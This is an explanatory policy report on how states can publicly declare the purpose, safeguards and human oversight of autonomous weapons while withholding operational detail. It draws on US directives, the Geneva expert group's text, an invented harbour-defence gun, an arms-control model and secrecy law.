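# What states can tell the public about autonomous weapons while keeping operational detail secret

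## What is an autonomous weapon, and what could a state say about one in public?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Selecting a target means determining which of the objects in front of the sensors to attack, and engaging it means attacking it. Some autonomous weapons date from the early 1990s and home in on a single kind of signal, while newer ones use AI to recognise what a camera shows.

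Governments that develop or buy autonomous weapons face calls to explain what the weapons are for, what limits them and who is responsible for them. They also have reason to keep secret how the weapons work, because an enemy who knows that can find ways to defeat them. A state can explain a weapon without revealing how to defeat it by issuing a declaration, a public statement about the purpose, safeguards and human oversight of a weapon or class of weapons.

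### American categories and the Geneva text

Much of the vocabulary in the public debate comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue another update. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the 2023 directive classifies weapons mainly by what the human operator does and much less by how sophisticated the machine is.

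The Pentagon's broadest category of autonomous weapon covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments*. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is unchanged. An existing example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, classes it as "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

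An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one whose operator can watch and override it but need not approve each engagement. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone in roughly these terms, with an "operator on the loop" who can step in if something goes wrong. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, which Just Security cites, the operator still makes the final call on each target the drone finds. A drone used that way functions as a semi-autonomous weapon.

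A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Some guided missiles fit this definition, since a person identifies the target and fires, and the missile then guides itself to it. So does the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air and then dives onto its target) made by the US company AeroVironment. In earlier versions, a human piloted it for most of the flight and gave up control only at the final dive. Its guidance could pursue the chosen target even after the radio link failed. Writers on the subject often call semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop", operator-supervised ones "human on the loop" and those without supervision "human out of the loop".

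In Geneva, a Group of Governmental Experts has worked on its own description under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person sets its target parameters beforehand or uses it only to damage objects. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that on 4 September 2026 the group had adopted by consensus a final report that includes a characterisation of these weapons.

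Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the group understood the characterisation to depend on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered wording based on the purpose of the design but had not adopted it. The semi-autonomous category in the US directive instead depends on what a weapon is intended to do. A drone that could choose its own targets, but whose operators always choose them, might therefore count as semi-autonomous under the directive and still fall within the Geneva characterisation. A state that uses "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" in a declaration should name the definition it has in mind.

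### The harbour system

An invented weapon, the harbour system, helps show what a declaration might contain. It is a gun with sensors at a naval port. Once an officer switches it on, its software classifies any boat that crosses a line of buoys into a marked zone as crewed or uncrewed. If it classifies the boat as uncrewed, the gun tracks the boat and fires unless an operator presses stop.

In US terms, the harbour system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because nobody approves its individual shots. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive already allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people in the static defence of manned installations against time-critical or massed attacks.

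The Geneva characterisation also covers the harbour system, because the navy has chosen a class of target, uncrewed boats inside the zone, and the software determines which objects belong to it. In den Bosch placed that arrangement within the characterisation and contrasted it with an attack on a particular formation that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves. If the gun could fire only at boats that the operator had picked out on a screen, it would be a semi-autonomous weapon.

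The navy holds four kinds of information about its gun.

A weapon's purpose covers its mission and its targets. The harbour system protects moored warships against uncrewed explosive boats, and the navy does not use it against crewed vessels, swimmers or aircraft. The exclusions matter as much as the mission because someone who knows only that the gun "defends the port" cannot tell whether a passing yacht is in danger.

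Safeguards keep the weapon within that purpose. They include limits of area and time, a means of shutting the weapon off, and testing. The draft by the GGE on LAWS contains a fair list of what a state might report under this head:

- restrictions on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements
- a way to deactivate the weapon in good time
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention

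Under US policy, the Congressional Research Service explains, a weapon must also break off or get more input from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. The navy might say that the harbour gun fires only inside the buoys, that each activation ends after a fixed period, that the gun stops if the operator's link fails, and that testers have tried all this against real boats in bad weather. It might add that the weapon has passed a legal review, which is a state's own check of whether it can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to carry out these reviews.

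Human oversight means the human decisions, limits, monitoring and responsibility that govern a weapon, from design to the review of what it did. A declaration can describe it mainly by stating which post-holders act and when. For example, the port commander authorises each activation, a trained operator watches the screen and can stop the gun, and the commander answers for the result. General formulas convey much less. The Pentagon requires that its weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but in a 2018 paper the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level. The Congressional Research Service notes that the standard does not require manual control, but refers to broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. If the navy announced only that its gun met this standard, the public would learn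 that people had made some decisions, but not which people or when.

Operational detail is information that would help an enemy evade, deceive or defeat the weapon, such as sensor thresholds, locations or rules of engagement (the orders on when a unit may fire). For the harbour system, it includes the size of boat that the radar misses, the number of boats the gun can handle at once, and the cue the software uses to classify a boat as uncrewed. An attacker who learned the cue might be able to fool the software just by putting a dummy at the wheel. Information about the same piece of equipment can fall into more than one category. The line of buoys is a safeguard that any fisherman can see, but how far beyond the buoys the sensors first detect a boat is operational detail.

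### Who needs to know what

People who live, work and sail near the port have the most practical need for information. They have to know where the zone lies, how to tell that the gun is active, what to do if a boat loses power and drifts into the zone, and where to report damage or injury. They have little use for the name of the official who approved the purchase.

That official also matters to the wider public. Citizens who will never see the port may still want to know what their government lets a machine do in their name, within what limits, and who is accountable if it sinks the wrong boat.

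Legislators need more information because they approve the funding and can change the rules. They need to know which weapons the ministry has approved or rejected, what the tests found, and where officials have skipped a step. Some of this will be classified, meaning that the government has formally designated it secret and restricted it to people with the right clearance. A legislature can ask for an unclassified report with a classified annex, an attached section that only people with clearance can read. According to DefenseScoop, Congress chose this form when it required the Pentagon to report annually on lethal autonomous weapons.

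Allies whose ships visit the port need to know how to avoid setting off the gun. They may also need technical data that the navy would never publish but can share privately. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, Marijan (2025) notes that states might arrange to share information within a close group of allies, though she finds it unclear how much even allies would share.

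Adversaries make it harder to inform the other audiences, but a navy would like them to know some things. If a rival's survey drone strays into the zone and the gun destroys it, the rival's government will interpret the event differently if it already knew of a fixed defensive gun with a published boundary. Such disclosure can serve as a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that states take to reduce mistrust. Marijan also warns that too much openness about how a system functions could show hostile actors how to poison its data or interfere with its operation.

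A state can brief one of these audiences alone, but a public declaration reaches all of them, so the state has to write every sentence with both the fisherman and the attacker in mind.

### Policy, class, weapon, use

Public statements also differ in how specific they are about particular weapons. The most general describe policy, the rules a state sets for all its autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is a public example, and the Department of Defense has published a summary of its main requirements. A state can publish its policy without disclosing anything else. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported, senior US defence officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

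A statement about a class of weapons is more specific. The navy might say that it has operator-supervised guns for port defence and allows none of them to fire on crewed vessels, without saying how many it has or where they are. A statement about one weapon would describe the harbour system, including its zone, its time limit and the officer responsible. The most specific statement describes one use. It might say that on a given night the gun fired on two boats, the port commander had authorised the activation, the operator did not intervene, and divers later found explosives in one wreck and fishing gear in the other.

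Information at one of these levels does not replace information at another. A policy requiring every such weapon to have an override does not show that this gun has one, and an accurate description of the gun does not show whether the override worked when the gun was used. Outsiders have the best chance of checking statements about a single use, since there may be wreckage and witnesses, but those statements can also reveal the most about how the weapon performs.

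### What else goes by the name of transparency

Officials and engineers who call for "transparency" in military AI often mean something other than public disclosure. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, calls for methods, data and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". A state could fully meet that standard without publishing anything. Marijan uses "internal transparency" for what a military's own people can know about how a system works, and "external transparency" for openness to other states or the public.

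Internal transparency has technical parts, two of which she takes from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Display transparency is a real-time view of what the system is doing. The harbour system's screen would provide it by marking the boat the gun is tracking and counting down to the first shot. Explainability is information about the factors behind a past action, such as a log that lets investigators work out why the software classified a dinghy as uncrewed.

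Marijan discusses other writers on military AI who doubt that explainability is what operators need most. Arthur Holland Michel prefers "understandability", which also accounts for the human's capacity to understand. Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that commanders need not be able to explain how a system works, as long as they know when it will and will not function correctly.

A weapon can score well on all of this and remain unknown to the public, and a state can publish pages about a gun that its own operators cannot follow. Still, the operator's view matters to one public claim, that "an operator can stop it." This is true of the harbour system even if the screen gives two seconds' warning, but hardly anyone could act that quickly. The navy would tell readers more if it also reported whether trained operators, watching the real display, had stopped the gun in time during tests. It could do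 so without publishing the number of seconds.

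## Why disclose anything, and why keep it secret?

In *Autonomous weapons systems and transparency* (2016), Sarah Knuckey, a legal scholar at Columbia University, made the main early case for discussing openness about these weapons. She noticed that lawyers debating whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war relied largely on forecasts of how good the technology would become and how well states would control it. Settling this would require detailed information about actual weapons and their use, and hardly anyone had discussed how lawyers might get it. Knuckey asked what governments should share, with whom and on what basis. She did not want that discussion to wait until states had agreed what to do about the weapons themselves, because in the meantime they might develop autonomy without any norms of information-sharing to promote lawful use, democratic legitimacy and their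 own security.

### The case for disclosure

The democratic case for disclosure is that a government uses force on behalf of its citizens, who cannot consent to what they do not know about. Autonomous weapons make such ignorance more likely. When a soldier fires a rifle, the important decision happens at the scene, perhaps in front of witnesses. With the harbour system, officials and engineers made much of the decision months earlier, when they chose the class of target and approved the software, and nobody outside the ministry saw them do it. Lucy Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) extends the idea of "meaningful human control" from military operations to democratic governance.

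A ministry can reply that citizens consent through their representatives, whom it can brief in private. In the Netherlands, members of parliament may read some documents only if they do not refer to the contents in public debate, according to J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, head of international law at the Dutch defence ministry, in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). A member who reads such documents before voting on the harbour gun cannot explain her vote to the people who live beside it. Private briefings therefore help a legislature supervise a ministry more than they help voters consent. Voters can make up their minds without much technical detail, though.

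Knuckey's argument about the laws of war would require states to disclose more. Its premise is that the legality of an attack depends on facts that only the state holds, such as how reliably the weapon distinguishes civilians from military targets. For the harbour system, a lawyer would want to know how often the software classifies a crewed boat as uncrewed. An attacker would want that number too, so the argument supports giving it to someone independent more clearly than it supports publishing it.

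General assurances are not enough. Marijan describes how Israel, after reports about the AI systems it used to generate targets in Gaza, denied that AI was selecting targets without human involvement but gave little information about how the systems worked. This did not satisfy its critics. A declaration that names the responsible officer would tell a dead fisherman's family whom to accuse, but a court might still acquit the officer. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out that it is difficult to hold operators criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand.

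Governments have answered part of Knuckey's question since 2016. Just Security's *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons* reported that several states at the debate, held in Geneva in 2014, suggested sharing good practice on legal reviews or being more open about them. Outsiders had long complained that they could not tell which governments carried out such reviews. In 2020 the Dutch defence ministry's advisers recommended releasing almost all of their past opinions on new weapons, with redactions where necessary, and the opinions are now online. But these reviews cover the weapon itself, not how a force uses it in a particular operation. Knuckey also asked how anyone would establish that a state had used an autonomous weapon lawfully, and that question remains open. Marijan does not expect outside bodies to evaluate or certify military AI in the near term.

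A more self-interested reason to disclose is the hope of preventing crises. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler warned in 2014 that autonomous weapons could affect crises, particularly where states fear that an adversary will try to deny them a clear picture of events. A rival that knows in advance what a machine does is less likely to mistake its programmed response for an attack that someone ordered. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours confidence-building measures partly because states can adopt them before they are ready to agree on limits.

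This works only if the rival believes the declaration and interprets it correctly. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* cites earlier research suggesting that transparency can cause misperception during crises. In the harbour example, suppose the navy has announced that an operator can stop the gun, and the gun then sinks a rival's survey drone by mistake. The rival may conclude that the operator saw the drone and chose not to stop the gun. The rival would find an accident easier to believe if the navy had also explained that an operator cannot always react in time.

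Some advocates also expect good practice to spread. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, recommended in *Governing autonomous weapon systems* (2021) that governments lead by example and share with other states and their own publics what they learn from setting standards. Boddens Hosang adds that a published review can help a state that is examining the same product, and can show a state without a review process how to set one up. But he presents this as a hope and names no state that has followed the Dutch example.

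Publicity might even weaken a norm. Carnegie and Carson argue that when states learn how many others break a rule, they expect less disapproval for breaking it themselves, and that news of a dangerous violation can push a threatened state to respond in kind. They found that US leaders concealed other countries' nuclear violations when those leaders thought the programmes could not be reversed and were likely to prompt imitation. This evidence concerns exposing violations, so it does not count against a state publishing its own good practice. But it suggests a risk in any scheme that would reveal, country by country, how few states keep a human in charge.

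### The case for secrecy

An enemy who learns how a weapon works can change tactics to defeat it. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, use the term "adaptation costs" for the harm a state suffers when others adjust to what it has revealed. When Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, it alerted Serbian leaders, who had mass graves destroyed and the evidence scattered. The harm is smaller where opponents cannot adjust quickly, or where they would adjust anyway. In Ukraine, commentators were discussing in October 2026 whether dummy targets could fool drones that home in with AI (LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо*, 2026), and they did not need a government declaration to raise the idea. So the risk of adaptation is a strong objection to publishing the cue that the harbour gun uses to recognise an uncrewed boat, but a much weaker objection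 to publishing that the gun exists.

Disclosure may also expose a weakness that the enemy had not suspected. Marijan cites political scientist Jon Lindsay's warning that adversaries have reason to move a conflict into conditions an AI system was not trained for. If the navy announced that it had tested the harbour gun in rain and heavy swell, an attacker might guess that it had not tested the gun in fog. The navy could instead say that it tested the gun in all conditions where it allows the gun to be used, without listing them. Facts that are harmless individually can still reveal something sensitive when combined, a problem that classification rules try to manage.

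Boddens Hosang answers both worries with practical advice. Officials should check whether the armed forces or the manufacturer have already released a fact before withholding it, since a good deal appears in procurement notices, company press releases and the specialist press. They can then redact what is really sensitive or move it to a classified annex. He concludes that the benefits of openness in Dutch weapon reviews "far outweigh any concerns or hesitations". However, he is secretary of the commission that writes the reviews, and his experience is with legal opinions, which need not contain much about how software behaves in combat.

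Ambiguity also has military value. An attacker who does not know whether the harbour gun needs a person's approval cannot plan to exploit a tired or distracted operator. But peaceful neighbours face the same uncertainty, and Marijan warns that secrecy about military AI can feed suspicion and arms races as states try to keep an advantage. A navy can preserve some ambiguity by describing its human oversight without disclosing the gun's range, its speed or how many boats it can handle. It loses some deterrence by doing so, and whether that is acceptable depends on whether the port is more likely to suffer a deliberate attack or an accident.

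Manufacturers also have secrets, including how they make a product and what goes into it. The Dutch ministry removed such details from some older opinions. More recent opinions omit them because the ministry now examines risks to its employees' health separately. Consumer safety law sometimes requires companies to publish information anyway. States need little of a company's code or training data to write a declaration, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason not to issue one.

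The fear that rivals will not reciprocate is harder to dismiss. Marijan notes that democracies tend to release more information than authoritarian governments, and an open state may inform a closed one without learning anything in return. This objection is strongest during a war. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. Yet some benefits of disclosure do not depend on what the rival does. Dutch voters can read Dutch weapon reviews whether or not Russia publishes any, and the harbour navy benefits when its rival knows where the zone lies, even if the rival never marks its own. Reciprocity matters much more when a state wants reassurance about the other side's weapons.

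### Enough to reassure, too little to exploit

A state may want to reassure a rival and still find that any disclosure informative enough to do so is too dangerous. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains how this can happen with a model of two states, one that could secretly arm and another that wants assurance that it is not doing so. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state will not try it, without revealing so much that the second state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

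The model is about agreements to limit arms, where openness includes voluntary reports as well as inspections and overflights. It therefore applies to a declaration that backs up a promise to a rival. Many declarations contain no such promise, and for them only the danger of exploitation still applies.

Let τ be the chance that the rival detects cheating in a given period. A deal based on openness is possible only if

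τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

where τ_min is the least openness that deters cheating and τ_max is the most that is safe for the state that opens up. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no level of disclosure will do. The lower limit comes from this condition:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here δ is the weight each state gives to the next period compared with this one, λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and k is what the attempt costs. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict. N is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once armed, and P is what it gets if the deal collapses. The left side is the reward the arming state risks losing, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

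The upper limit comes from a second condition:

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is the rival's expected value from conflict, given what it has learned, and C is what the arming state gets with no deal and no openness. The left side is the total the two states could get by openly breaking the deal, the rival by attacking or counter-arming and the arming state by closing itself off and arming. The right side is the total value they have to divide. If the left side is larger, no division can keep both states in the deal.

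In an invented case, the port state, which owns the harbour system, promises its rival not to build a roaming version that hunts ships at sea without an operator. Suppose δ is 0.9, so the total to divide is 10. Secret work costs 0.1 per period and succeeds with a probability of 0.2. Conflict is worth 6.5 to the rival. It is worth 2 to the port state, or 6 if that state has already built the roaming weapon. Without a deal the rival would choose conflict, so C is 2. The second condition then becomes 3.42 + 0.9W ≤ 10, so W can be at most about 7.31.

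| What the port state declares | Chance of detecting cheating | Chance needed to deter it | Rival's value from conflict (limit 7.31) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.32 | 6.5 | Fails: too little reassurance |
| Human oversight, with activation records | 0.50 | 0.32 | 6.5 | Passes |
| Sensor performance | 0.90 | 0.49 | 7.5 | Fails: too easy to exploit |

The activation records help because the rival can compare them with what its own ships observe. Sensor data would reveal a forbidden upgrade more reliably, but they would also show the rival which boats the radar misses. The last row assumes this knowledge cuts the port state's value from conflict to 1, so deterring the port state takes a higher chance of detection. If the oversight declaration had raised the chance of detection only to 0.25, no row in the table would pass.

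Coe and Vaynman also show that without this trade-off a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state could open up until cheating was too risky. Distrust alone therefore does not explain why arms control is rare. Their historical cases support this. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The lack of reassurance contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, and France would not accept limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count through espionage.

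Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between disclosure and secrecy to be severe for capabilities that are small, quick to deploy or hard to tell from permitted ones, and where inspectors would have to enter military sites full of other secrets. Autonomous weapons seem closer to these cases than warships, which are easy to count from outside, because a gun that waits for its operator before firing may look exactly like one that doesn't.

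### Sharing secrets with a trusted body

A state can avoid part of this trade-off by showing its secrets to an organisation that will keep them confidential. Carnegie and Carson explain in *Secrets in Global Governance* that deleting the sensitive parts may not work, because states have reasons to lie and a conclusion without its evidence is hard to believe. An international organisation with secure procedures can examine the evidence in confidence and publish only its conclusion. In the model's terms, this raises the chance of detecting cheating without raising the rival's value from conflict.

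The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential information given to its prosecutor. American officials, who had long argued with the tribunal over classified evidence, then shared intelligence that helped to indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information. In a separate statistical study, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they found that stronger protection of secrets at the International Atomic Energy Agency led states to share more intelligence and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

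Much of this evidence concerns states that disclose information about other states. The harbour navy would be disclosing its own secrets and would have less to gain, although Carnegie and Carson note that a state may share secrets to clear its name. A closer precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose founding treaty requires it to protect what it learns about military facilities. A similar body for autonomous weapons might watch the harbour gun's trials and vouch for the navy's claim that trained operators had stopped it in time. It would also need a technical way to check that the gun in the trials was the gun at the port.

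Trusted bodies also have weaknesses. A state can influence whom such a body investigates by choosing which secrets to share, and others may then doubt the body's neutrality. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), Russia did so when the atomic agency drew partly on member states' intelligence to suggest that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Member states can also leak information, even if the body's own security is good. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that in 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme gave the Associated Press a document to strengthen the case against it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for national agencies and international inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

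### Can an attacker use information about human oversight?

The invented case rests on the assumption that a rival gains no military advantage from learning how people oversee a weapon. Advocates of disclosure often rely on that assumption, but it does not always hold. Suppose a navy announces that a human approves every shot its patrol drones fire. An attacker can infer that each shot depends on a link to that human, and that jamming the link may stop the drones from firing. If this raised the rival's value from conflict to 7.4 in the example above, the oversight declaration would fail as well.

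How much a state gives away by announcing that a human controls a drone depends on what the enemy already does and how the control link works. Russian forces jam Ukrainian drones without waiting for such an announcement. A force can also protect the link by using a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. An enemy who learns that a human controls such a drone has learned little about how to stop it.

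A force can instead make the drone less dependent on its operator. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment described growing use of drones that complete their mission after jamming cuts the link to their operator. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that human oversight remained critical in decisions to engage. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has since warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will displace human targeting altogether. Under that pressure, the claim that "a human approves every shot" may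 become true only while the link holds. A careful declaration would have to specify whether human approval is still required once the link is jammed.

The harbour system is different because its operator does not approve individual shots, so losing the link to the operator does not necessarily stop the gun. But if the navy has declared that the gun stops when the link fails, an attacker knows that cutting the link will disable it. Local fishermen have good reason to want the same information, since it means the gun will not keep firing when nobody can stop it. The navy might publish it and protect the link with buried cable and a guarded control room. If it cannot protect the link, it has to choose between informing the fishermen and keeping the information from attackers.

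Disclosing other details of oversight carries similar risks. An attacker who knows how long each activation lasts can wait for it to end, and one who knows that a single operator watches the screen can send several boats at once. But an attacker gains very little from learning that the port commander authorises the gun and answers for what it does.

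## Where does oversight information end and operational detail begin?

An official preparing a declaration about the harbour gun has to decide whether an attacker could use each fact. Rules on official secrecy offer tests for this, though nobody wrote them for autonomous weapons.

### The American harm test

In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009, sets the test for classifying information (the full text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page). An official may classify information only if it belongs to one of eight categories, its release "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and the official can identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified.

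One category is "military plans, weapons systems, or operations", and another covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and installations. Almost everything the navy knows about its gun would fit one or the other, so whether a detail can be kept secret depends almost entirely on whether revealing it would cause damage. An official could easily describe the damage from revealing the size of the smallest boat the radar can detect, because attackers would build smaller ones. The official would find it much harder to describe any damage from revealing that the port commander authorises each activation.

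The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. So if the gun sank a fishing boat, the navy could not hide the incident just because it was embarrassing. It could still classify the part of the inquiry that explained which feature of the boat caused the software to misidentify it. The ban is hard to enforce because an official who wants to avoid embarrassment can often find a security reason as well.

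The order directs officials to use a classified addendum, whenever practicable, when secrets make up only a small part of a document. A declaration with a classified annex would follow the same pattern.

The order still appears to be in force, since Lauren Harper refers readers to it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026. She notes that executive order governs almost all classification except that of nuclear weapons information. A president could therefore rewrite the test without asking Congress. Harper considers the phrase "damage to the national security" vague and wants Congress to have it defined. She adds that the State Department sometimes approves a document for release and the CIA then insists on keeping it secret.

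Her figures also show that officials rarely apply the harm test afresh. In 2017, the last year with government-wide numbers, they made 58,501 original decisions to classify something and 49 million derivative ones, in which they carried an earlier decision over into a new document, or more than 800 for each original decision. For a weapon like the harbour gun, much would depend on the classification guide, which lists what staff should treat as secret. If the guide listed "human oversight arrangements", staff would keep marking them secret even though nobody could say what harm disclosing the port commander's role would do.

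### The Tshwane Principles

The Tshwane Principles, published as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), set a stricter test. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres wrote them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. The principles draw on national and international law but do not themselves bind any state.

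Under the principles, a government that wants to withhold information must show a real and identifiable risk of significant harm. That risk must outweigh the public interest in disclosure, and secrecy must be the least restrictive way to avoid the harm. The government must give specific reasons, and a minister's certificate that disclosure would be harmful is not enough. The American test for classifying information does not weigh harm against the public interest, so if an official can describe some damage from disclosure, the information may be kept secret however much the public needs it.

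The drafters accept that states may keep secrets about the "production, capabilities, or use" of weapons, and about protective measures that work only if they are secret. But they list other kinds of information that governments should presumptively publish without waiting for a request. Several of these bear on an autonomous weapon:

- the laws and regulations under which the state may take life, including interpretations that officials treat as authoritative
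- the identity of anyone whose death the state is responsible for, and the circumstances
- the existence of military units, the names of the officials who head military authorities, and the main lines of their budgets
- the fact of military action, its general size and scope, and the reasons for it

Under the Tshwane Principles, a government may never withhold, on national security grounds, the laws that authorise killing or information about serious violations of the laws of war.

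These categories can conflict. An order about when the harbour gun may fire is both an authoritative rule on taking life and information about the use of a weapon. Under a sensible reading, the state would publish the limits, such as the rule that the gun must not fire on crewed vessels, but keep the settings secret, such as the score at which the software treats a boat as uncrewed. The principles do not settle whether a state may conceal that it has an autonomous weapon. Under them, no state should hide that it has nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, but publishing information about the ordinary weapons it holds is only good practice.

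### Harmless facts that become harmful together

Both tests are easiest to apply to a single fact, but an attacker can combine two facts to learn something that neither reveals alone. Suppose the harbour buoys lie 600 metres from the moored warships, a distance anyone can measure on a chart. To reassure local people, the navy announces that the operator always has 20 seconds to stop the gun from firing after it begins tracking a boat at the buoys. A boat doing 40 knots covers about 20 metres a second. An attacker can therefore work out that such a boat will get about 400 metres past the buoys before the gun fires, which leaves the gun about ten seconds to sink it before it reaches the warships.

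Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. In a 2005 note in the *Yale Law Journal*, summarised in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, David Pozen traced its use in disputes over requests for government records. He thought the theory essentially valid but objected that officials applied it too broadly and in ways nobody could disprove. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, likewise found it uncontroversial as a description of the world but saw a problem with its use as an argument. Charles Davis, a scholar of government secrecy, told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that a government can use it to justify withholding whatever it considers dangerous.

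Critics object that this argument could justify classifying anything. Even a trivial fact might reveal something when combined with others, and an official does not have to know what those other facts are or who has them. Someone asking for the harbour gun's legal review cannot prove that no enemy could combine it with something else.

One possible limit comes from Executive Order 13526, which lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if the combination reveals an association or relationship that meets the harm test and that the separate facts do not reveal. The calculation about the fast boat would qualify, because an official can name both facts and what follows from them. A bare warning that "an adversary might piece things together" should not be enough.

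American courts may not enforce that limit firmly, because they give substantial weight to what agencies tell them about classified material, but they do sometimes demand a better explanation. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), a man had asked for records of how the FBI used the mosaic theory when it handled records requests. The D.C. Circuit overturned a lower court's ruling in the FBI's favour because the bureau had not adequately explained its decisions, but it did not restrict the theory itself.

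Declarations can also reveal secrets in combination over time, because each one adds to those before it. This problem may grow as AI takes over more classification work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will try out an AI system for classification decisions. An Air Force notice had described the existing decisions as prone to error and frequent over-classification. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that such a system might speed up an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary infers something sensitive from documents released piece by piece. A navy that publishes a declaration every year should read each draft alongside all the earlier ones.

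### What the United States disclosed about drone strikes

The closest precedent for a declaration is what the American government disclosed about its drone strikes on suspected terrorists away from recognised battlefields. The government faced a similar demand to explain its rules, show who made the decisions and account for the dead, without helping the people it was targeting. The drones were not autonomous weapons, however, because people controlled them and chose the targets.

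President Obama signed a set of rules for such strikes in May 2013. According to Siemion's *Presidential Policy Guidance* (2017), his administration published a three-page fact sheet about the rules but kept the 18-page document classified. It released a redacted version in August 2016. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had sued for the document, says a court order led to the release.

The redactions in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) show how officials separated oversight information from operational detail. Officials disclosed the requirement of "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. They also disclosed the preference for capture, the legal review by the agency's general counsel, and the circumstances in which the president had to decide personally. They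 redacted one of the conditions for every operation, one item that each operational plan must contain, and the list of information to include in a suspect's profile. Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture* called the result "fairly modestly redacted".

The document had been marked Top Secret, a level that Executive Order 13526 reserves for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The marking applied to the document as a whole, so not every paragraph was necessarily that sensitive. Still, the public had waited three years for standards and procedures that officials could separate from the secrets by redacting the document.

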